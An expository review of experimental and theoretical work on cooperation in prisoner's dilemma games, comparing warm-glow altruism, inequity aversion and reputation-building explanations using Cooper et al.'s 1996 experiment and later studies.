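A theorist can explain any choice by saying that the player liked it. Andreoni and Samuelson recognise that a set of preferences may merely happen to match some experimental results, so they derive new predictions and test them. Another way to address this is to measure the preferences separately. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede Game* (2026) did this for a related game, in which players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the stakes grow. Participants who departed from self-interest in the game scored as more prosocial on the separate measure.

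Andreoni and Samuelson assume that cooperating becomes more attractive, relative to defecting, as the partner becomes more likely to cooperate. A player's threshold, α, is the probability of the partner cooperating at which he starts to prefer cooperating himself. It is below 0 for an unconditional cooperator and above 1 for someone who defects in any one-shot game.

For a single round of Cooper and colleagues' game, the warm glow is a special case, with α = (350 − d)/150. Suppose d is uniformly distributed between 125 and 425 points. A quarter of players are then egoists, a quarter are unconditional cooperators and half are conditional cooperators. In the only equilibrium, the half of players with a d of at least 275 cooperate. Andreoni and Samuelson get a unique outcome because they assume that thresholds vary widely, which rules out the large cluster of identical altruists that produced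 three equilibria above.

In a two-round match, cooperating in round 1 makes a player seem more likely to cooperate in round 2, which makes the partner more willing to cooperate then. Some people whose thresholds are too high for them to cooperate in a one-shot game will therefore cooperate in round 1. If round 2 matters enough, even players who would defect in any one-shot game cooperate in round 1 and plan to defect in round 2. The model combines social preferences with reputation building.

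Andreoni and Samuelson recruited 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin in 2002. Each played 20 two-round matches, each with a new partner. In each round, a subject could either pull x points toward herself or push 3x points to her partner. Pulling is defecting, and it earns her x more than pushing whatever her partner does. For each pair, the computer randomly chose values of x for the two rounds that summed to 10. A pair therefore earned 20 points in a match if both players always defected and 60 if both always cooperated.

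The warm-glow model has no conditional cooperators in this game. Defecting raises a player's payoff by x whether the partner cooperates or defects, so anyone whose d exceeds x cooperates with everybody. If people's choices here depend on what they expect the partner to do, their taste for cooperating must vary with the partner's behavior.

| Share of the stakes in round 2 | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 2 | Average earnings of a pair |
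|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | no stakes | 25.4 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |
| 1 | no stakes | 10% | 24.2 |

Cooperation in round 1 rose steeply as round 2 became more important, as the model predicts. Across matches with stakes in both rounds, subjects cooperated 44 percent of the time in round 1 and 20 percent in round 2. When all the stakes were in one round, cooperation did not depend significantly on which round it was. A pair's earnings peaked when round 2 carried about 65 percent of the stakes.

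If the population contained only egoists and a few tit-for-tat players, round 1 cooperation would jump suddenly as round 2's share of the stakes rose. With 10 percent tit-for-tat players, every egoist should defect in round 1 until round 2 has about 77 percent of the stakes, and cooperate in round 1 beyond that. The gradual climb in the table fits a population with many different thresholds better, but it is not decisive, since egoists who disagreed about the number of tit-for-tat players would also switch at different points.

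Most of the extra cooperation in round 1 looks strategic. Of the 232 pairs who both cooperated in round 1 with something still at stake, only 26 both cooperated again, and in 127 both defected. A taste for cooperating with cooperators should have led more of them to cooperate again. In the matches with only one meaningful round, where pretending is useless, 10 to 13 percent of choices were cooperative, which is roughly what preferences alone produced in this experiment.

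Andreoni and Samuelson point to two patterns that their model does not explain. Cooperation fell with experience, from 34 percent of choices overall to 26 percent in the last ten matches, though the gap between the rounds persisted. Subjects also cooperated more when less was at stake, which is why they cooperated more in round 2 than in round 1 when round 2 carried only 10 to 30 percent of the stakes. Without random variation in tastes, the model predicts no cooperation after both players defect in round 1, yet 19 percent of the choices that followed were cooperative, mostly when the stakes were small. In the model, multiplying all the payoffs by the same amount changes nothing. A warm glow of fixed size would explain the effect of stakes better, since a d of 2 points would make someone give up 1 point but not 9.

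### Fairness and reciprocity

In other theories, people care about how the points are divided, or about why their partner acted as he did. These theories differ from the warm-glow model in their predictions about who will cooperate in a one-shot game.

*Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2013) uses the best-known model of *inequity aversion*, a dislike of unequal payoffs, proposed by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in 1999. A player subtracts from her own payoff α points for every point by which her partner is ahead (envy) and β points for every point by which she is ahead (guilt). Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β and that β is below 1.

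In Cooper and colleagues' game, defecting on a cooperator puts a player 1,000 points ahead, so it is worth 1,000 − 1,000β to her. She prefers to cooperate if β is at least 0.2. Against a defector she always defects, because cooperating would leave her with nothing and make her envious, so inequity aversion can create conditional cooperators but never unconditional ones.

It also makes one-shot cooperation hard to start. If a share r of partners cooperate, she cooperates when

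r(1,000β − 200) ≥ (1 − r)(350 + 1,000α).

Even if guilt is as strong as the assumptions allow and envy is no stronger than guilt, a player cooperates only if r, the probability she assigns to the other player cooperating, exceeds 0.62. If people judge each other correctly, either more than three fifths of them cooperate or nobody does, so inequity aversion cannot produce a one-shot cooperation rate of, say, 20 percent with these payoffs.

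*Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (2016) proposes a different taste, a premium that players receive only when both cooperate, but it runs into a similar difficulty. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, a player cooperates only if r is at least 350/(150 + premium). If a fifth of others cooperate, she would need a premium of at least 1,600 points, twice what mutual cooperation pays. The warm glow explains low cooperation rates better because it rewards players for cooperating even when their partner defects.

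In theories of *reciprocity*, a player's kindness depends on her partner's kindness. In Matthew Rabin's (1993) version, a player's satisfaction depends on what she believes her partner intends, which depends on what she believes he expects of her. In David Levine's (1998), people care more about a partner's payoff if they believe the partner is altruistic. Because these theories work through beliefs about motives, they do not reduce to one number per player, as the warm glow does. They also predict that responses to the same payoffs will differ depending on how those payoffs came about, so experimenters can distinguish them from the warm glow.

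Reciprocators and inequity-averse players answer defection with defection, so an egoist in a long match can profit by imitating them. Duffy and Muñoz-García analyse a two-round match between a known conditional cooperator and a player whose degree of guilt she doesn't know. He cooperates in round 1 whether or not he feels guilt, and if he feels little he defects in round 2, which they call "backstabbing". She learns nothing from round 1, so she enters round 2 with her prior belief, which must be high enough for her to cooperate in a one-shot game. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, that again means more than 62 percent, so a small doubt about his selfishness isn't enough.

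### When nobody knows how kind the others are

In all these theories except that of the unconditional cooperator, a player's choice depends on her guess about other people. The 2016 article on the premium for mutual cooperation calls this the assurance problem. In one of its examples, three quarters of the players prefer mutual cooperation to cheating a cooperator, but only half of all players cooperate in a one-shot game. Another quarter would cooperate with a partner they trusted, but they defect for fear of being cheated. If the second player sees the first one's move before choosing, every first mover in the same population cooperates, and so do three quarters of the second movers.

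Lukyanov and Li (2025), in *Belief Diversity and Cooperation*, consider a partner who may be an "honest" type who always cooperates. Cheating an honest partner carries a moral cost, so players cooperate, even in a single round, if they think the partner is likely enough to be honest. An egoist would exploit such a partner. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs and a moral cost of 1,000 points, a 31 percent chance of meeting an honest partner would be enough for a player to cooperate, even if all other partners defected.

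Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, works with plain altruism: a player adds to her own points some fraction, a, of her partner's. If she thinks the partner will cooperate with probability q, she cooperates when a is at least

((P − S) + qK)/((T − P) − qK), where K = (T − R) − (P − S).

With the payoffs in Cooper et al. (1996), K is −150. A player needs an a of at least 0.54 to cooperate if she is sure that her partner will defect, but only 0.25 if she is sure that he will cooperate. Expecting cooperation makes her more willing to cooperate, so beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If a is uniformly distributed between these two values, there are exactly two symmetric equilibria. Everyone cooperates in one and nobody does in the other, even though the players, the payoffs and the (correct) beliefs about the distribution of altruism are the same. When K is positive, so that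 temptation outweighs the fear of being exploited, the equilibrium is unique.

Hashidate presents this as new for preferences over how payoffs are divided, but Cooper and colleagues' warm-glow model already had several equilibria for much the same reason. The all-or-nothing result also depends on everybody being a conditional cooperator, since full cooperation is impossible if some players are egoists.

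Hashidate's treatment of players who distrust their own estimate of how kind others are is more distinctive. The less such a player trusts her estimate, the more pessimistic the version of it she acts on. Below a certain level of confidence she defects, even if her original estimate was right and would have justified cooperating. There is some evidence that the source of a belief matters as well as its content. *Conditional cooperation under uncertainty* describes an experiment that varied the chance that a subject's partner would cooperate. Subjects responded differently depending on whether they had read a description of that chance or learned it by sampling.

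Hashidate suggests checking for the two equilibria by having separate groups of subjects play the same one-shot game with the same payoffs. If cooperation depends on which belief a group settles on, some groups should have high cooperation rates and others low ones. If it depends mainly on how altruistic people are, the rates should cluster around a single middle value.

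## The 1996 experiment of Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross

A player who will never meet her partner again has no use for a reputation, so if reputation were the only source of cooperation, no one would cooperate in one-shot games. Cooper and colleagues had one group of students play the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every time and another group play it ten times in a row with the same partner. Earlier experimenters had seen cooperation in both settings, but most had run only one of the two, so it was hard to tell how much repetition added to cooperation.

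The players were undergraduates and graduate students at the University of Iowa, each at a separate computer terminal. An experimenter read the instructions aloud, so everyone knew that everyone else had heard them. The instructions did not mention cooperating or defecting, and players chose between actions with neutral names such as R1 and R2.

Points worked as chances in a lottery. After each round, one of the players drew a ticket numbered from 1 to 1,000, and everyone who had earned at least that many points in the round won a dollar. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had devised this procedure in 1979 to remove the effect of players' attitudes to risk. If the points were money, a cautious player might defect only because cooperating can leave her with nothing. With a single prize, more points mean a better chance of winning it, so players should want as many points as possible whatever their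 attitude to risk. The sums were small. Defecting on a cooperator raised a player's expected earnings by 20 cents, and players went home with between $4 and $16 after an hour to an hour and a half.

### Keeping the one-shot games separate

Changing partners after every round does not by itself produce one-shot games. Suppose a player defects on her first partner, who then defects on his next partner, and so on until someone in this chain meets the first player and defects on her. If she foresees this, she has a selfish reason not to defect. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1988 that the fear of such *contagion* can sustain cooperation among egoists who change partners at random in an infinitely repeated game. So if an experimenter only shuffles the players, they may still be cooperating because of its effect on future rounds.

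Cooper and colleagues split the 40 players in their one-shot treatment into a red group and a blue group of 20 each. Over 20 rounds, each red player met each blue player once, in an order that made contagion impossible. The experimenters explained the order to the players with a smaller example of four red players (1 to 4) and four blue players (a to d). The table shows whom each red player meets.

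| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red 1** | a | b | c | d |
| **Red 2** | b | c | d | a |
| **Red 3** | c | d | a | b |
| **Red 4** | d | a | b | c |

Red 1's choice against Blue a in round 1 cannot affect Blue d, whom she meets in round 4. Blue players never play each other, so a can influence d only through another red player. Blue a meets Red 4, Red 3 and Red 2 in rounds 2, 3 and 4, but each of them has already played d one round before meeting a. Longer chains of influence fail for the same reason: after meeting a, Red 4 goes on to b and c, but Red 1 has met each of them a round earlier.

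The arrangement is a circular version of Robert Townsend's turnpike model, in which one line of travelers heads east and another heads west at the same speed. The people you have yet to meet are ahead of you, while those you have already met go on to meet travelers behind you, so news of your conduct never reaches anyone you will meet later. Kamecke (1997), in *Rotations*, proved that a matching scheme keeps the incentives of a one-shot game only if players' conduct cannot affect how later partners treat them, and that this rotation meets the condition efficiently.

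The rotation limits how long an experiment can last. With two groups of n players, the experimenter runs out of new partners after n rounds, so forty players allow at most 20 rounds. Chakraborty (2023) also notes this drawback in *Motives behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The rotation also doesn't stop players from learning. Someone whose first five partners all defect may conclude that most people do, and stop cooperating. That changes what she expects of strangers, but it gives nobody a reason to try to make a good impression.

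### Ten rounds with one partner

The repeated treatment had 30 players in three cohorts of ten. Cooper and colleagues first had each of them play ten one-shot games, to give them the same amount of practice as the others. Each player then played two ten-round matches, each with a different anonymous partner. Players saw their partner's choice after every round but learned nothing about how a new partner had played before.

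The warm-up games did not use the rotation. Each cohort had an eleventh member, who left after the warm-up, and over eleven rounds every player met every other player once and sat out once. Contagion was possible in principle. Cooper and colleagues argue that it made no difference, because they saw the same behavior under both matching schemes in an earlier experiment. That experiment used a coordination game, so it is only partial evidence about the prisoner's dilemma. This matters little, however, because the main comparison excludes the warm-up games.

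The comparison is between the last ten rounds of the one-shot treatment and the two ten-round matches, before which both groups had already played ten one-shot games. Embrey and colleagues later used the raw data from the matches to calculate the cooperation rates for the first and last rounds.

| | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot games, first ten | 38% | – | – |
| One-shot games, last ten | 22% | – | – |
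| First ten-round match | 52% | 60% | 20% |
| Second ten-round match | 57% | 67% | 27% |

Participants cooperated with strangers they would not meet again, though less as they gained experience. They cooperated more than twice as often with a partner they kept for ten rounds. In the last of those rounds, which is itself a one-shot game, they cooperated in 14 of 60 cases, or 23 percent, almost exactly the rate among experienced players in the one-shot treatment. About a fifth of choices were therefore cooperative when players had no further rounds with the same partner, and something about having future rounds added another 30 to 35 percentage points.

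### Who cooperated in the one-shot games

If every player were an egoist who made no mistakes, nobody would cooperate in the one-shot games, yet the cooperation rate was 22 percent. If altruists always cooperated and egoists never did, 22 percent of the players would be altruists. But only one of the 40 players cooperated in all of the last ten games, so Cooper and colleagues rejected the idea that the cooperators cooperated unconditionally.

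Instead they examined each player's record. In their model, an altruist intends to cooperate and an egoist intends to defect, but either may do the opposite by mistake in any round. The most likely classification is therefore altruist for a player who cooperated in more than half of the ten games and egoist for one who cooperated in fewer than half. Players who cooperated in exactly half remain unclassified. A player's mistake rate is how often he or she departed from the action of the assigned type.

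| | Altruists | Egoists | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten games | 15% | 62.5% | 22.5% |
| Last ten games | 12.5% | 85% | 2.5% |
| Average mistake rate, last ten games | 28% | 14% | – |

The share of altruists hardly changed, while cooperation fell from 38 to 22 percent. Much of the fall came from players who cooperated exactly half the time at first and less often later. Cooper and colleagues classed only one player as an egoist in the first half and an altruist in the second. Their altruism model cannot explain the decline unless players learn, because nothing else changes between one-shot games.

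They then used the estimated shares and mistake rates to predict how often each outcome would occur in the last ten games. The model predicted that both players would defect in 60.6 percent of games, and they did in 62 percent. It predicted that both would cooperate in 4.9 percent, and they did in 6.5 percent. One player was predicted to cooperate while the other defected in about 34 percent, and this happened in 31.5 percent. The differences are far too small for a statistical test to reject the model, and Cooper and colleagues concluded that conditional cooperators who sometimes make mistakes best explain the one-shot data.

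This fit is less impressive than it looks. Their formula for the chance that both players defect adds up every combination of types and mistakes, but the sum equals the overall chance that a player defects, about 78 percent, multiplied by itself. Since the rotation decides who meets whom, any account that gets the average cooperation rate right will predict the same frequencies. A model in which each of the 40 players independently has a 22 percent chance of cooperating would fit equally well.

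The better evidence for altruists is that some players had a stronger tendency to cooperate than others. If all 40 had cooperated at random with the same probability, we would expect about three to defect in all ten games, and there would be only about a one in three chance that anyone cooperated in more than half of them. Instead, 14 players always defected and five cooperated more than half the time.

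The estimate of 12.5 percent rests on only five people, though, and three of them cooperated in only six of their ten games. If each of those three had cooperated one time fewer, the estimate would have been 5 percent. The estimate also leaves much of the cooperation unexplained. Of the players' 400 choices, 89 were cooperative. Altruists made 36 of these and the one unclassified player made five. The other 48, more than half, came from players whom the model treats as egoists, so under the model they must be mistakes. An altruist may have good reason to defect if she no longer expects the others to cooperate, but an egoist is always better off defecting. It is hard to believe that people got such a simple choice wrong one time in seven after ten rounds of practice. Nine of the 34 supposed egoists cooperated in three of their ten games.

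Some of these players may have been conditional cooperators with less confidence in their partners or a weaker taste for cooperating. Cooper and colleagues calculate that when others cooperate 22 percent of the time, a conditional cooperator needs a warm glow of about 317 points to cooperate. Anyone whose warm glow is between 200 and 317 will therefore defect and be counted as an egoist, although she would cooperate with a partner she trusted. The 12.5 percent is thus an estimate of how many people have a strong enough taste for cooperation to cooperate among mostly uncooperative strangers. The number who would cooperate with a steady partner for reasons other than money could be much larger.

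### The matches and the reputation model

The reputation model predicts cooperation in a ten-round match, so results from one-shot games cannot refute it there. Cooper and colleagues instead looked at how each pair played, and counted a pair as inconsistent with the model if either player cooperated after either had defected, or if either cooperated in the last round.

Only three of the 30 pairs passed the test. When Cooper et al. judged players one at a time, 15 of the 60 records (two for each of the 30 players) were consistent with the model. Even these figures may overstate the model's fit, because a player who defected in all ten rounds passes the test without building any reputation.

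They also compared the model's predicted cooperation rate with the actual rate in each round. For egoists to cooperate in round 9, their belief that the partner is a conditional cooperator must have risen to 0.31, which requires many egoists to stop cooperating before then. The predicted rate therefore falls from almost 70 percent in round 1 to below 10 percent by round 5. The observed rate began at about the same level but stayed above 50 percent through round 9, then fell to 23 percent in round 10.

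Cooper and colleagues chose the most cooperative equilibrium in which egoists mix between cooperating and defecting in all the early rounds. But the reputation model has other equilibria. They considered one of these, in which all egoists cooperate with certainty until the last round, easy to reject. Others lie between these two. If the prior is 7/52, or 13.5 percent, egoists can cooperate with certainty in the first seven rounds. Cooperation then falls to about 44 percent in round 8, 19 percent in round 9 and 6 percent in round 10. Cooperation collapses towards the end, as it did in the experiment, but too early. It also starts at 100 percent, whereas at least a third of the players defected in round 1.

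So no single version of the model with a shared prior matches the data, but the mismatch is less damaging than it looks in their graph. The real curve resembles a mixture of players who defect from the start and players who cooperate until very near the end. Players with different priors would produce something like this, since an egoist who thinks that hardly anyone is a conditional cooperator has no reason to begin cooperating, while a more optimistic one does. The model assumes that everyone starts with the same prior and knows that everyone does. Relaxing that assumption might save the reputation-building explanation, but it would also make the theory harder to test, because an experimenter could fit nearly any curve by choosing the right spread of priors.

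### Why altruism alone does not fit either

If reputation building does not explain the cooperation in the matches, perhaps the players were more altruistic than the one-shot games suggested. Repeated play can lead altruists to cooperate when they would not do so with a stranger, so a higher cooperation rate in the matches is not in itself evidence of reputation building. Cooper and colleagues give two reasons why altruism can't be the full explanation.

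First, the cooperation rate was still above half in round 9 and then more than halved in the next round. If only altruists had cooperated, it would have dropped once, after round 1, and then stayed level.

The second reason is that the observed cooperation rates in rounds 2 to 9 would require more than 70 percent of the players to be altruists. That is over five times the share that Cooper and colleagues estimated from the one-shot games, and far above the roughly 8 percent at which egoists in a ten-round match start to gain by imitating altruists.

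Their own estimate of 12.5 percent is above this limit. On these figures, egoists who understood the game had good reason to cooperate at first, so altruism alone is not a stable explanation even if one accepts a small number of altruists. If altruists were forgiving or egoists unsophisticated, altruism could explain more of the cooperation, but the collapse in the last round would still need explaining. Some conditional cooperators may have expected their partners to defect then, and defected themselves to avoid getting nothing. But they would expect this only if they thought that some of the people who had cooperated for nine rounds were egoists.

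### How much of the case against reputation holds up

The title *Cooperation without Reputation* fairly describes the one-shot games. The rotation removed any strategic reason to cooperate, yet players still cooperated in more than a fifth of their choices after ten rounds of practice. Reputation is therefore not necessary for cooperation, but the one-shot games do not show how much it contributes when players meet repeatedly. Nor do they explain why the group that played ten-round matches cooperated 30 to 35 percentage points more often than the group that played only one-shot games. Most of that difference disappeared in round 10, when a reputation was no longer useful.

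The case against reputation in the matches depends mostly on the consistency test, which is stricter than the test applied to altruism. Cooper and colleagues explained the one-shot games with a model in which egoists make mistakes 14 percent of the time, but in the matches a single mistake disqualified a pair. Suppose a pair follows the reputation equilibrium and the first defection comes in round 5, near the average that Embrey and colleagues found in these data. Both players should then defect in each of the five remaining rounds. If each of those ten choices has a 14 percent chance of being a mistake, the pair will make no mistakes only about 22 percent of the time. On that assumption, we would expect six or seven of the 30 pairs to pass even if every pair were following the theory. Three did, and chance could account for the difference.

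Mistakes cannot explain the gap between the predicted and observed curves in the other comparison, because a 14 percent chance of accidentally cooperating would not raise a predicted cooperation rate from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. The gap must have another cause, such as the choice of equilibrium, different priors or players who are not egoists.

The test treats all players as egoists, as Kreps and colleagues' model does, but the one-shot games had just shown that some of them probably were not. A real altruist may well cooperate in round 10 with a partner who has cooperated for nine rounds. When Cooper and colleagues drop the last-round condition to allow for this, the share of consistent pairs rises from 10 to about 30 percent. In the other 70 percent, somebody cooperated after a defection, and the presence of altruists and reputation-building egoists of the kind in their model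 is not enough to explain those pairs.

Some of those players may have been trying to repair a relationship. In the version of the theory with tit-for-tat players, cooperation can resume after a defection, so a test that forbids this covers only one version of the reputation model. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a broader set of "irrational" types might have fitted the data better, since Fudenberg and Maskin proved that suitable types can support a wide variety of equilibria. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) repeat this suggestion in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, along with the finding that only a quarter of the records fit. The test therefore cannot rule out every reputation model, but a theory that can fit any pattern by adding types gains little support from not being ruled out.

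Other players may still have been learning how the game works. Each played only two ten-round matches, and the ten one-shot games beforehand gave no practice at playing repeatedly with the same partner. Embrey and colleagues measured how often players' choices fitted a *threshold strategy*, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round or until someone defects, then defects for the rest of the match. In these data, 30 percent of play fitted such a strategy in the first match and 50 percent in the second. In two other experiments with ten-round matches, the figures started at 29 and 42 percent and reached about 80 percent by the twentieth match. The Iowa students played much like beginners in those experiments. A model of fully informed players may describe a first match poorly but become more accurate by the twentieth.

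Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, add that with so few matches Cooper and colleagues could not analyse how behavior changes. The sample of pairs was also small. Three consistent pairs out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent, and that range assumes the pairs were independent, which they weren't quite, because each player belonged to two of them. The experiment also used only one match length and one set of payoffs, which favored cooperation unusually strongly. Defecting on a cooperator gains 200 points, while mutual cooperation yields 450 more than mutual defection. The ratio of these two numbers, 0.44, is the lowest among the eleven combinations of payoffs and match length that Embrey and colleagues collected from five experiments, and in most of the others it is above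 1. The high rates through round 9 might not hold if the temptation to defect were stronger.

These objections show only that a rate of 10 percent is weak evidence against reputation building, not that the players were building reputations. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1993), drew the opposite conclusion from similar averages. Cooper and colleagues reply that averages mislead when so few individuals play as the theory requires. They are right that a declining average proves little, but a strict test of individuals that allows no room for error is not neutral either.

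### Combining the two explanations

Cooper and colleagues concluded that "neither altruism nor reputation building alone can explain our observations". The reputation model wrongly predicts no cooperation in the one-shot games, and it predicts the wrong time path in the matches. Altruism explains the one-shot games, but not why cooperation is so high in the matches or why it collapses at the end. They suggested a mixed model, in which repetition encourages more altruists to cooperate and gives egoists a reason to imitate them. This model would explain why cooperation is higher in the matches and why it drops in round 10, but they judged that it still failed to match the path of cooperation before then.

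They also saw a difficulty in adding mistakes to the mixed model, in which egoists cooperate early on only because altruists will punish a defection. Suppose that everyone is supposed to cooperate in round 1, and that altruists make mistakes 28 percent of the time and egoists 14 percent, as in the one-shot estimates. A defection in round 1 must then be a mistake. If altruists are 12.5 percent of the population, seeing a partner defect raises the probability that the partner is an altruist to about 22 percent. An altruist who reasons like this has less reason to punish, and an egoist who knows it has less reason to cooperate, so cooperation might unravel. Cooper and colleagues left the full analysis to others. The result depends on the estimate that altruists make more mistakes than egoists, which came from five people, some of whose "mistakes" may have been deliberate.

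Chakraborty later estimated a similar mixture of player types in a new experiment. Ninety students at the University of British Columbia played eight five-round matches in which the payoffs shrank each round to either three quarters or one quarter of their previous size. In the model, players of every type could be uncertain about their partner's strategy and might therefore cooperate to keep the partner cooperating. Some types cared only about their own payoffs, some also cared about the partner's, some got a fixed bonus for cooperating, which is the warm glow of the 1996 model, and some got a bonus only when both players cooperated.

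The shrinking payoffs help separate these types. In the steeper treatment, the payoffs in round 5 are 1/256 of those in round 1. There is so little to gain from a reputation that only a large warm glow could justify cooperating in round 1, and a player who feels one that large should cooperate in the final rounds whatever the partner does. Instead, players tended to copy the partner's last action, and only 4 percent cooperated unconditionally.

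Chakraborty estimates that 40 to 49 percent of the players were selfish, 36 to 45 percent valued mutual cooperation for its own sake, 6 to 20 percent cared about the partner's payoff, and 1 to 4 percent felt a warm glow from cooperating. These figures support the view that cooperation in repeated games comes from selfish and unselfish players together, but they don't support the form of altruism that Cooper and colleagues used to represent the unselfish players.

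## Experiments that switch reputation on and off

Cooper and colleagues varied whether players would meet again, but they could only guess what the players believed about one another. The reputation model explains cooperation by those beliefs, so a more direct test would raise, lower or remove a player's doubt about the partner's type and see whether cooperation changes too. Several experimenters have tried this in different ways.

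### Paying some players to be trustworthy

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, set the level of doubt themselves. Their subjects played a lending game in which a lender decided each round whether to make a loan, and the borrower then decided whether to repay it. The lender gained if the borrower repaid and lost if the borrower reneged. Each borrower played eight rounds, each with a new lender who knew how the borrower had treated the earlier ones. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma in which only one player is tempted to cheat.

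Most borrowers earned more in a single round by reneging, but the experimenters gave a small share of borrowers a different payoff table, under which they earned more by paying back. Everyone knew the size of this share, but only the borrower knew which table she had.

In the sequential equilibrium, a borrower who prefers to renege imitates a trustworthy borrower in the early rounds, then becomes more likely to renege as the last round approaches.

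After many repetitions, the subjects played roughly this way, except that borrowers paid back more often, and later in the game, than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders arrived with a "homemade" prior, a belief that some borrowers with the ordinary table would prefer to pay back anyway. The borrowers' behavior makes sense if lenders put that share at 17 percent. If 10 percent of borrowers had the trustworthy table, lenders would have put the total chance of a trustworthy borrower at 0.10 + 0.17 × 0.90, or about 25 percent.

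Almost any theory can be made to fit the data by adding a number chosen afterwards, so Camerer and Weigelt tested the 17 percent belief in new sessions. They gave every borrower the ordinary table and worked out what the equilibrium would be if lenders still held that belief. According to Cox and colleagues, the new data matched this prediction surprisingly well.

A later experiment gave stronger evidence against the theory. Cox and colleagues report that Neral and Ochs (1992) got similar results in a version of the same game, but that when they lowered the borrowers' payoffs, players responded in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction.

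The prediction itself is odd. Suppose a borrower gets 12 points for reneging, 7 for paying back and 4 if she gets no loan. Near the end of the game she must be indifferent between reneging now, which ends her credit, and paying back in the hope of one more loan on which to renege. If the next lender lends with probability l, this requires

12 + 4 = 7 + 12l + 4(1 − l),

so l is 5/8. If reneging pays only 9 points, the same calculation gives l = 2/5. Lenders should therefore lend *less* often to a borrower who is less tempted to cheat. They do this in the equilibrium only because their choices have to keep her indifferent, and real lenders have no reason to care about that. A homemade prior cannot rescue the prediction, because the prior does not appear in the equation.

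Lending games support the general idea that people behave well while being trusted still benefits them, but the exact probabilities the equilibrium requires fit the data much less well.

### Partners, strangers and computers

In *Rational Cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller studied the same question using the prisoner's dilemma itself. Each player earned 7 points if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 12 and the cooperator 0. Each subject made 200 choices in one of four treatments, which Embrey and colleagues describe.

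| Treatment | Opponents |
|---|---|
| Partners | 20 ten-round matches, each with one person |
| Strangers | 200 one-shot games with changing people |
| Computer50 | as Partners, but with a 50% chance in each match of facing a tit-for-tat computer |
| Computer0 | as Partners, but with a 0.1% chance of facing the computer |

The Partners and Strangers treatments differ in whether subjects play the same opponent again. The two computer treatments keep the repeated play but vary the probability that the opponent is a commitment type, which is the prior probability in the reputation model.

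A 50 percent chance of meeting a tit-for-tat opponent should have a large effect. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects gets 75 points, while one who always defects gets 48. Against an opponent who always defects, a player who cooperates once and then gives up gets 4 points less than one who defects throughout. Even if every human opponent defects, cooperating at the start therefore earns more on average when the chance of a tit-for-tat opponent is above 4/31, or about 13 percent, which is far higher than 0.1 percent.

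Averaged over the session, cooperation in almost every round was highest in Computer50, followed by Partners, Computer0 and Strangers. The difference between Partners and Computer0 was not statistically significant, but both were significantly below Computer50 and above Strangers. By the end of the session, more than 60 percent of subjects in the three treatments with ten-round matches cooperated in round 1. The rate stayed above half for at least six rounds and dropped below 10 percent in round 10.

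Andreoni and Miller saw strong support for the reputation model because subjects cooperated more when they would play the same partner again, even more when that partner was more likely to be a tit-for-tat player, and hardly at all in the last round.

Andreoni and Miller also found evidence of altruism. Subjects in the Partners treatment cooperated a good deal although the experimenters had not planted any cooperative players, so if they were building reputations, they must have believed that some of the others were not egoists. The Strangers treatment suggested that this belief was correct. In an earlier abstract of the same work, Andreoni and Miller reported steady cooperation among players who could not build reputations, which did not deteriorate even after 200 one-shot games. They called this "homemade altruism" and concluded that people's beliefs about how common altruists are may be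 accurate. Kreps and colleagues' model requires only that players believe some others are not egoists, but that belief is easier to accept if it is true, because experience will not correct it.

Embrey and colleagues describe the Strangers results less favorably, noting that cooperation fell below 30 percent in the last ten rounds. Both accounts can be right if cooperation declined from its starting level and then settled.

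The Strangers treatment is also less clean than the rotation Cooper and colleagues used. Playing 200 games without meeting anyone twice would take more than 200 people, so subjects almost certainly met some opponents more than once, and contagion was possible.

### What a comparison of partners and strangers can tell us

Economists often compare how people play with fixed partners and with changing partners, because the comparison seems to isolate strategic motives. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2011) report that fixed partners have cooperated more than changing partners in experiments on bribery, trust, conflict, gift exchange and the prisoner's dilemma.

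Results from public goods games have been less consistent. In these games, each member of a group decides how much of their money to put into a common fund that benefits everybody, and an egoist playing once contributes nothing. In 1988 Andreoni found that strangers contributed more than partners, the reverse of what reputation building implies. Croson's *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996) repeated the experiments but did not reproduce his findings. Her results were compatible with strategic play, which his were not, but incompatible with simple learning. Cox and colleagues cite a survey by Andreoni and Croson that found little evidence of reputation building in repeated public goods games. In that survey, restarting the game seemed to raise contributions more than keeping the group together did.

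When partners do cooperate more than strangers, egoists need not be the reason. Reuben and Suetens point out that conditional cooperators may expect more cooperation from a steady partner, which would also produce the pattern Andreoni and Miller found.

The Computer50 treatment is ambiguous in the same way, because learning that half the opponents are sure to return cooperation gives both egoists and conditional cooperators more reason to cooperate. The collapse in the last round is better evidence that the players were egoists. Someone whose opponent has cooperated for nine rounds in Computer50 should think it at least 50 percent likely that the opponent is the computer, which will cooperate in round 10. A conditional cooperator should then be willing to cooperate, but very few subjects did. However, someone who would feel bad about cheating a person may not feel bad about cheating a computer.

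### Asking about the last round separately

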